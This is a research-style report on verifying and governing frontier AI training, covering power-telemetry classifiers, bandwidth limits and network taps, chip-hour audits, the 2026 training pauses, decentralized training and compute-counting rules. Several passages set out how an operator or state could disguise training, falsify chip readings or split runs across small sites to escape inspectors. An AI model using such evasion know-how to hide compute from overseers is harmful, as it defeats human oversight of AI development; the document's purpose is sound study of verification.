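A third study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, tested only ordinary workloads on a single GPU. The researchers used software to measure how closely various power recordings resembled those from training Meta's Llama models. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were classed as similar. Inference and the training of an image-recognition model were less similar, while the training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary between similar and dissimilar. The only examples of forbidden behavior this method needs are recordings of ordinary training, which is convenient for an inspector. However, a training run of an unusual model might not resemble those examples closely enough to be flagged.

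The accuracy figures depend on how common training is. More than half of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, but a cloud provider might find training on only a small fraction of its chips. Suppose it checks 10,000 chips once each, and 100 of them are training. At the study's rates, it would correctly flag 99 of those, but it would also wrongly flag about 300 others, because the classifier mislabels 3.06% of non-training work as training. About three out of four flags would therefore be false. Repeated checks would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by a job that consistently resembles training.

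Large runs should be easier to recognize than these averages suggest. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, because communication between the chips provided more clues. Their classifier also recognized more than 99% of work on GPU models missing from its training data, so a regulator could perhaps use the same software at many sites.

Whether the readings are trustworthy depends on who controls the software that reads the chips. A cloud provider controls it, so a customer can't easily falsify the results, but an operator that owns its chips could send an inspector false readings. The probe avoids this problem but requires physical access, probably continuous monitoring on site, and at least one sensor for each chip observed. Cheaper sensors might be good enough, because Gargiulo and Kulp's results hardly changed when they used only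 one in every 256 measurements.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult if a state was trying to hide what the work was. They thought classification might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly labeled examples from the same site. The 2026 results are somewhat better than that forecast. But Rahman and Tajdari used only about 117 GPU-hours for all their experiments, and a state could use far more computing time to find a disguise that works.

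### Why reinforcement learning is harder to classify

Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. Reinforcement learning is estimated to take about 10 FLOP per parameter per token, and 4 of those go to generating and scoring the model's attempts. Inference probably takes up a larger share of the time, because chips generally reach lower utilization when generating text than when training on it. Its share rises further if a developer discards many attempts without training on them.

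A classifier could correctly label most five-second samples of power use as inference and still misclassify the project as a whole. The developer may also generate attempts on one group of chips and update the model on another. The first group would then look like an ordinary inference service, although it would mainly produce training data.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether an observer could recognize reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's runs include supervised training, distributed training, fine-tuning and disguised training, but they list no category for reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of conventional training. To recognize a reinforcement learning run, an observer would probably have to track the data moving between the chips that generate the model's attempts and the chips that use those attempts to train it.

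### Traffic between chips and through the gate

Network traffic distinguishes conventional training from inference particularly clearly. In training, groups of chips that hold copies of the same model must repeatedly combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to its parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through an example using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. If each training step lasts ten seconds, a group has to send and receive roughly 270 gigabytes per second. For inference, the same group only has to receive questions and send answers. If it has 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, it needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, almost 200,000 times less.

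Scher and Thiergart favor bandwidth limits between groups of chips because training typically requires more communication between groups than inference does. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than 15 days. A conventional training run needs thousands of such exchanges, so it would be too slow to be practical, while many inference services could continue.

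Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100 GPUs in two servers. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the servers, while answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, still below their limit of 1 megabyte per second. A form of training that communicates less often reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still large enough to set off the alarm. Unlike the classifier studies, they did not report a false-alarm rate across many workloads.

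The traffic limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin used suited four chips. It would need to be higher in practice, since they estimate that a group of 72 could need 1.4 megabytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions. They acknowledge that the prototype's reports are trivial to falsify because the operator's own computers ran the monitoring software. A dependable version would need separate network equipment. They report that Amodo, a hardware company, has built a prototype that limits the traffic of individual server trays.

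A bandwidth limit doesn't prevent training within a group of chips, and it may not prevent reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning to future work, along with methods that update only a small part of the model.

Network taps go further by recording what the traffic contains. In a proposal published through the University of Oxford, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device for every connection between a data center and the outside world. For each packet of data, the device would:

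1. overwrite parts of the packet that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers to which both sides contribute;
2. compute a hash of the contents and send it to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the original data;
3. let the operator watch the line to the inspectors, to make sure that nothing except hashes gets through.

Inspectors could later demand the original data behind any hash. A secure cluster would check that the data matched the hash and re-run the declared work, without showing the inspectors the data. The hashes would stop the operator from changing its account of the work afterward.

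The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of a training run out through the network, but it would not detect a secret run while it was happening. It would work only if inspectors also guarded the building, since an employee could otherwise carry the results out on a hard drive. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, so there are no error rates for ordinary or disguised work. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Taps on the connections between chips could reveal more about the computation. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two groups have already built prototypes of network taps.

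### Accounting for all the chip-hours

If the operator declares its work, inspectors may not need to classify every job, because they can re-run samples of the declared work, as in Shavit's scheme. Suppose the operator has falsely declared 8% of its chip-hours, about the share of a year's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would have to re-run 28 randomly chosen pieces of equal length to have a 90% chance of picking a false one. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need 287. These figures assume that every false declaration fails the check. But honest results can differ slightly between runs, so inspectors must allow some tolerance, which a dishonest operator could try to exploit.

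Re-running the declared work can confirm it, but can't show that the operator did nothing else. To check that, inspectors need to know how much work the chips did in total. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating this total with power meters and other physical sensors, but a later study by Baker and two others found that power readings alone are a poor way to estimate it.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying, where it stores the data and the voltage it runs at. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work the same energy reading could conceal:

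hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead uncertainty] ÷ r_min

Here, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_min is the least that a hidden operation could use. The overhead uncertainty is the range of energy that cooling, idle chips and other equipment might have used. Suppose a declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, a hidden one uses at least 0.8, and the overhead is known exactly. The operator could then hide up to half as many operations as it declared, if the chips had time to run them.

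On A100 GPUs, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the total number of operations the chips could perform in the declared number format. The limit can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical maximum, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a practical schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. When they gave the inspector much more information, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit fell to 0.059.

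If those fractions also held for 100,000 H100s over 100 days, the remaining uncertainty would still be large compared with the legal thresholds:

| What the inspector knows | Share of capacity that could stay hidden | Hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power reading only, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 9.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Power reading only, practical schedule | 0.41 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Most additional information | 0.059 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |

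In the best case, the inspector could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP at this site but not one of 10²⁵. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really took place. It concerns the amount of computation, not the type, so it doesn't contradict the finding that power readings can be used to recognize training. But it does mean that an energy total can't replace chip logs or records of network traffic.

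### Security features on the chip

The best evidence might come from the chip itself, which could keep a signed log of the programs it has run. Baker and colleagues consider such features the most transparent option. Some are already common, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. But a log is useful to an inspector only if the operator can't alter it, and it is doubtful that current chips could resist tampering by a determined state that owns them.

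Rahman and Tajdari describe the protections that would be needed before inspectors could rely on a chip's own readings. The operator must be unable to change the readings at their source. The chip must sign them, so that nobody can replace them with readings from another job or an earlier day. It must also be possible to verify that the monitoring software is genuine. Their results assume these protections, which they have not built.

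*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes a method meant to work without trusted hardware. It gives a chip small tasks and measures how long the chip takes to respond and how it uses memory. A chip that is also running undisclosed work should take longer. These measurements indicate how heavily someone is using the chip, but they are not enough for an inspector to recognize training. Kimpson and colleagues object to this type of test because it runs on hardware that the operator controls.

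A secure processor attached to existing chips, like the one suggested for location checks, could also compare a chip's memory with the declared work. But Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies needed for verification had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in training in August and September 2026, but the methods available to outside observers could have done little to confirm that training had stopped. An announced pause should be an easy test, because the companies are well known, have large sites and want to be believed.

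A data center's power use drops suddenly when a large job shuts down, but according to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, it also changes abruptly when a job starts, fails or saves its progress. An electricity company that noticed a drop would not know whether training had been paused or routinely interrupted. The drop might also be brief, since the AI company can use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments. If the AI company pauses only some of its training, such as certain reinforcement learning runs, the site's power use might hardly change.

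An inspector with fast meters could have checked whether the rhythm of training had disappeared. But Kimpson and colleagues published their detector only in October 2026, after testing it on simulated data. The inspector would also have needed a meter at every site the company used because confirming a pause, unlike detecting a training run, requires ruling out training at all of them.

The public therefore had to rely on the companies' statements about what they had stopped and for how long. A cloud provider could better check those statements, at least for the chips it rented to the companies, by comparing their usage before and after the announcement. Both companies have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could examine a future pause more directly by asking for the records of which jobs ran on which chips.

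## Does large-scale training still need one large site?

A developer's largest training runs are much easier to detect from outside if each takes place at one large site. Companies have begun to link several very large data centers for a single run, but each data center is still as visible as before. A run spread over many small sites would be much harder to find. Several groups have shown that such runs work, though the largest published one used only about a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading 2025 model.

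### Why the chips must exchange data

A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, and one chip would take far too long to train it. Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains how they match each division to a suitable link.

| What the developer divides | What the chips exchange | Usual link |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic within each layer of the model | Partial results, many times per step | Inside one server, at hundreds of gigabytes per second |
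| The layers, with a few on each group of chips | Intermediate results, passed from one group to the next | Between servers, at tens of gigabytes per second |
| The training data, with a copy of the model on each group of chips | Gradients, once per step | Whatever capacity is left |

The last division is the easiest to spread over long distances, because the groups exchange gradients only once per step. But in conventional training, no group can start its next step until it has the combined gradients from all of them, so a slow link or a broken chip can hold up the whole run. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

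The capacity of the link between sites is a bigger obstacle than distance. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, which hardly matters if each training step takes several seconds. But the gradients that sites exchange can fill hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that conventional training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over home internet connections.

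### Exchanging data less often

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, summarize how it works:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
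3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point.
4. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared model. They then start the next round from the result.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, and θ₁ to θ_M for the parameters that the M sites have reached at the end, the average change is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M.

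For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of gradients or parameter changes takes up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. Suppose the training run has 100,000 steps of ten seconds each and every site has a connection of 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). Sending one set then takes 320 seconds.

| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 1,000 |
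| Data each site sends during the run | 20,000 TB | 200 TB |
| Average speed needed to keep up with training | 160 Gbps | 1.6 Gbps |
| Share of time spent training, if sites stop for each exchange | 3% | 76% |

Even with 100 times less traffic, each site in this example loses about a quarter of its time waiting. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of the waiting by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them.

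However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be worse than any of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to two copies descending into neighboring valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on a hill. Epoch AI cites experiments in which sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The number of sites also matters, since a developer using eight sites instead of one needed about 1.5 times as much computation for the same result.

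Google's more recent results are better. Douillard and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips, and the models did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. In their version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no group has to wait for the others. A central program merges the changes from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. A group that fails can rejoin later.

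*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Data centers can often get that much capacity from existing internet connections. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training.

Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with broken chips and use spare ones. In simulations of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the method kept 88% of capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue without its failed parts. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. A company that adopts the method for reliability also depends less on having its chips in one place.

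### Several very large sites

The biggest companies' main reason to use several sites is that it is easier to find several hundred megawatts of electricity in each of many places than several gigawatts in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could carry out a 10-gigawatt training run this way. The company would build data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and link them with 4,800 km of optical fiber. Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the estimated total used to train xAI's Grok 4.

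The scenario uses conventional training, in which the sites exchange data after every step. Each step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, to keep the run at most 5% longer than at a single site. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 km. The links would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Yet the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

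Companies have already taken smaller steps in this direction:

- Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings.
- NVIDIA tested the training of a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centers 1,000 km apart.
- Microsoft plans to connect its largest AI data centers, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, into a network for training across several regions.

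Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, though it was unclear how many sites were used or how far apart they were. It also quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

These examples show that a single run can span several sites, but companies still prefer large campuses. With several sites, the long links between them can fail, the software is more complicated, and the builder needs permits in several places. A future training method might also need more communication than the links could carry, whereas a single campus could probably handle it. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about 1 gigawatt and to link sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

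Linking sites in this way doesn't make them hard to find. The smallest site in Epoch AI's scenario would use 300 MW, well within the range that analysts already find in satellite images. By the usual H100 conversion, that site alone could complete a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so inspectors would have a reason to visit it even if it weren't linked to others.

Training across several sites makes it harder to judge how large a run could be. The capacity of the largest known site no longer sets an upper limit, so an observer has to add up all the sites that one developer could use together. Rules that count clusters separately can also miss this combined capacity. Under the 2023 US order, for example, a company could have kept two linked clusters in different data centers each just under the limit and reported neither, though it would still have had to report a large enough training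 run.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in early 2025 that these developments wouldn't prevent monitoring, because only around a dozen companies owned enough data center computing power for frontier models, even across several locations, and a government could track those companies' chip purchases. They also expected that anyone who used many smaller sites would have to lay a conspicuous amount of fiber between them. Their argument about ownership is still strong, but Google's experiment weakens the one about fiber, since a developer that exchanges data less often may not need to build new links.

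### Many small sites

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over the ordinary internet. The run used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Volunteers could join or leave at any time, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger) coordinated the work and rewarded contributors. Each volunteer needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, about one server. At least 70 took part over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one update.

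Each round of 30 training steps lasted 20 minutes. The contributors then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging compressed changes, so their chips were training about 94.5% of the time. Each contributor sent mainly its largest changes and kept the rest for later rounds, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

The resulting model performed about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense reasoning, it scored 80.6%, behind both. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distributed training. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and by 2026 the best models were far ahead of it.

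A developer could train a model the size of Covenant-72B without distributing the work. About 140 H100s could perform the required 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, and they would fit into 18 servers in one room. Covenant-72B is therefore better evidence that distributed training works than that it gives a developer access to more computation.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B on much less powerful equipment. The run took 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. The model's layers were divided among the contributors, so nobody needed a chip with enough memory to hold the whole model. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, and its results came close to those of a centralized run.

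The table gives estimates of the training compute for four such runs, based on their parameter and token counts. The last column compares each estimate with the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.012% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
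| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.005% |

In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record, saying that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile and 1 Gbps connections. The number of parameters alone doesn't show which run was larger, because a model of that size would have to train on about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's computation. 0G Labs has since begun to retrain its model in public and promises to release it, which should make the claim easier to check.

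None of these projects tried to hide. They recruited contributors publicly, and anyone can count Covenant-72B's participants on its blockchain. Regulators may find it harder to decide who has to report such a run than to detect it. In Avraham and colleagues' system, no contributor ever holds the complete model. But their company, Pluralis Research, organized the run and operated the service that admitted contributors, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as the developer. Deciding who has to report would be harder for a future network without an organizer.

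### Will small sites catch up?

Frontier training will probably stay at large sites. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to leave training over the internet to smaller firms, because a company that can afford a frontier model can also afford an efficient data center. Efficiency losses may also grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation suggests that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a centralized one. A developer would need about 174,000 H100s instead of 29,000 to match a centralized run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. It would avoid having one conspicuous building, but it would have to obtain and operate six times as many chips without anyone noticing.

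The extrapolation goes far beyond the eight sites in the experiments, and the true loss could be smaller. Douillard and colleagues find that their method compares better with conventional training as models get larger. Still, even Prime Intellect, which specializes in distributed training and trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, used a centralized cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3 run.

The main reason to think distributed training could catch up with frontier training is that it is growing faster. According to Epoch AI, the largest distributed runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen before 2030, but it thinks the necessary techniques exist and the main obstacle is collecting enough chips.

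Folding@home and Bitcoin give some idea of how many chips a training network might attract. At its peak, Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has shown that a training network could pay nearly as well.

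Recent runs also suggest slower growth than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B, reported about 15 months after INTELLECT-1, was eight times as large. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, so the table shows how long distributed runs would take to grow from Covenant-72B's size at each rate, counting from March 2026.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B | At 20-fold growth a year | At fivefold growth a year |
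|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ | 21 | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 10²⁶ | 210 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,040 | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |

Even at the slower rate, distributed runs would pass the EU's threshold in early 2028 and the US states' threshold in 2029. The most advanced models would be much larger by then, so a regulator can probably rely on large sites for some years to watch only the leading developers, but for less time to enforce a fixed threshold. Epoch AI similarly concludes that distributed projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centers.

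Reinforcement learning may shorten that time, because sites that generate the model's attempts need to exchange much less data than sites that update it. They receive new versions of the model and send back text. They can use a version that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new one. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used about four times as much computation as those that updated the model. A developer could therefore distribute most of the computation without using DiLoCo, though it would still need somewhere to do the updates.

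### If a developer wants to avoid detection

Volunteer networks are a poor guide to what a determined company or government could do, since either could buy its own chips and might accept extra costs that a commercial developer would not. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated this case to test the common assumption that frontier training needs large, detectable clusters. He concludes that a determined developer could exceed all existing and proposed compute thresholds while keeping every site too small to require registration, even under a limit as strict as the 16 chips in MIRI's draft treaty.

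The simulation extrapolates a long way from real experiments. Rahman based its main efficiency estimates on models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training at once, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes the developer has enough fresh training data and is willing to keep a secret project going for years, and acknowledges that both assumptions favor the developer.

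Covenant-72B was a partial test of the simulation, and its compression worked better than Rahman had originally assumed. That makes his conclusion fairly credible for a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. For 10²⁶ FLOP, his conclusion is still a forecast, since that is about 200 times the compute of any published decentralized run.

Rahman still sees a role for compute governance. He recommends combining chip registries with whistleblower programs, challenge inspections, and ordinary intelligence and police work. He would also require owners to register hardware above a threshold for memory as well as speed, because a site's memory restricts the size of the model it can train. He expects little from limiting sites' bandwidth or monitoring internet traffic.

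Distributed training needs more chips for the same result, which favors chip registries, but the advantage may be small. If distributing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP took six times as many chips, the developer would need about 0.12% of the chips delivered by late 2025 instead of 0.02%, so a registry would still have to account for nearly 99.9% of them to rule out such a run. Distribution may help whistleblower programs more, because a developer with many sites needs people to install and repair the chips at each one, and a slower run gives those people longer to come forward.

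## What counts as one training run, and can outsiders estimate its size?

Distributed training spreads a run over many places. Developers also spread the work over time and over several models, which makes it hard to say where one run ends and the next begins. A law with a compute threshold has to define which computation counts, because the same model can be above or below 10²⁶ FLOP depending on the definition. Outsiders estimating the size of a finished model's training face the same problem with less information.

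### From one run to a chain of them

A developer usually starts with small experiments to choose a design and settings. It then pretrains the model and improves it through reinforcement learning and other post-training. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, generated by another model. The developer may also use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. After release, the developer often trains the same model further and publishes updates.

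For years an observer could treat pretraining as the whole run without much error. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024. Researchers then found ways to get much more out of post-training, and developers began to scale it up quickly. Epoch AI cites one estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months if pretraining stayed constant. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last much more than a year.

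Together, the experiments also use a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Many experiments change a model's parameters, so they are literally training runs, but few would come near a threshold on their own.

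### How the EU and California count

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under them, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and any later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, even after release. The provider must estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists.

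The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then make several exceptions:

| Computation | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer builds into the new one | Yes |
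| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The exception for distillation is hard to justify in terms of capability, since much of a small model's skill may come from the larger one. But if the larger model's training counted, the same computation would count again for every model distilled from it. The exception for public data is practical, because a developer often can't tell which text on the internet came from a model. In principle, though, a developer could exploit this exception to lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

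Providers may estimate the total from the model's design or from the chips used and how long they ran. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The resulting model has used 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but neither company would have to notify the Commission under the usual criteria. The second company stayed below a third, and the first isn't responsible for work that others did on their own behalf. The Commission could still designate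 the model. It also admits that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the test.

California's rule is much shorter. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10²⁶ total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification. The statutory definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or a margin of error.

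### A model on both sides of 10²⁶

The difference between the rules can decide whether a model is covered. Consider an invented model with 200 billion active parameters:

- The developer pretrains it on 50 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × N × D, that takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Reinforcement learning on 10 trillion tokens, at 10 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 2 × 10²⁵.
- A larger model with 1 trillion active parameters generated 15 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. That took 3 × 10²⁵, but the developer kept only a third of the text.
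- Six months after release, the developer does another round of reinforcement learning, on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 3 × 10²⁵.
- The developer had earlier trained the larger model on 50 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10²⁶.

| What the count includes | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| + reinforcement learning before release | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
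| + generating the synthetic data the developer kept | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| + generating the data it discarded | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| + reinforcement learning after release | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| + training the larger model | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The Commission's method would give a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ at release. A developer in California could argue that generating data isn't part of the training run and put the total at 8 × 10²⁵. The model would then become a frontier model only during the update, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

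An outside observer would have little chance of noticing that moment. The update needs about 8,800 H100s for 100 days and draws 12 MW, compared with 41 MW for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Much of the work would also look like inference on a power meter, as would generating the synthetic data. Even an observer who measured every job correctly would still need to know which jobs contributed to which model.

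### Estimating a finished model from outside

Independent researchers usually begin after the developer has announced a model. They have three ways to estimate its training compute.

| Starting point | What the researcher has to know | How far off the estimate can be |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Active parameters, and tokens at each stage | About 12–20% for the formula itself; far more if either number is a guess |
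| Hardware and time | Number and type of chips, days, utilization and number format | 1.7 times if utilization is 30% instead of 50%; twice if the format is wrong |
| Benchmark results | Scores of similar models whose compute is known | Tenfold or more if training methods have changed |

The formula based on parameters and tokens works well for open models, whose developers often publish both numbers. Researchers can use the hardware method when a developer has described its cluster but not its model. If the developer discloses little about either, the last resort is to find models with similar benchmark scores and assume they used similar compute.

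Estimating compute by two methods, where possible, can reveal discrepancies, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. An unnamed model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which at 50% utilization comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6 × N × D formula, reaching that total would have taken about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as the Commission gives for any other model in its examples. Either utilization was much lower than 50% or the chips did a lot of work that the formula leaves out, such as running a larger model for distillation.

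Epoch AI's public database *AI Models* grades its estimates of training compute by their uncertainty. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. If an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP is graded "likely", the true value could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. Even with a "confident" estimate, a regulator could be sure that a model's training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP only if the estimate was above 3 × 10²⁶. These estimates are precise enough for studying trends over many models, but often too imprecise to show that a particular developer broke a reporting law.

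No well-documented estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5". Mythos 5 is Anthropic's and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's, so the figure is an informal guess about the largest models of the time rather than a measurement of either.

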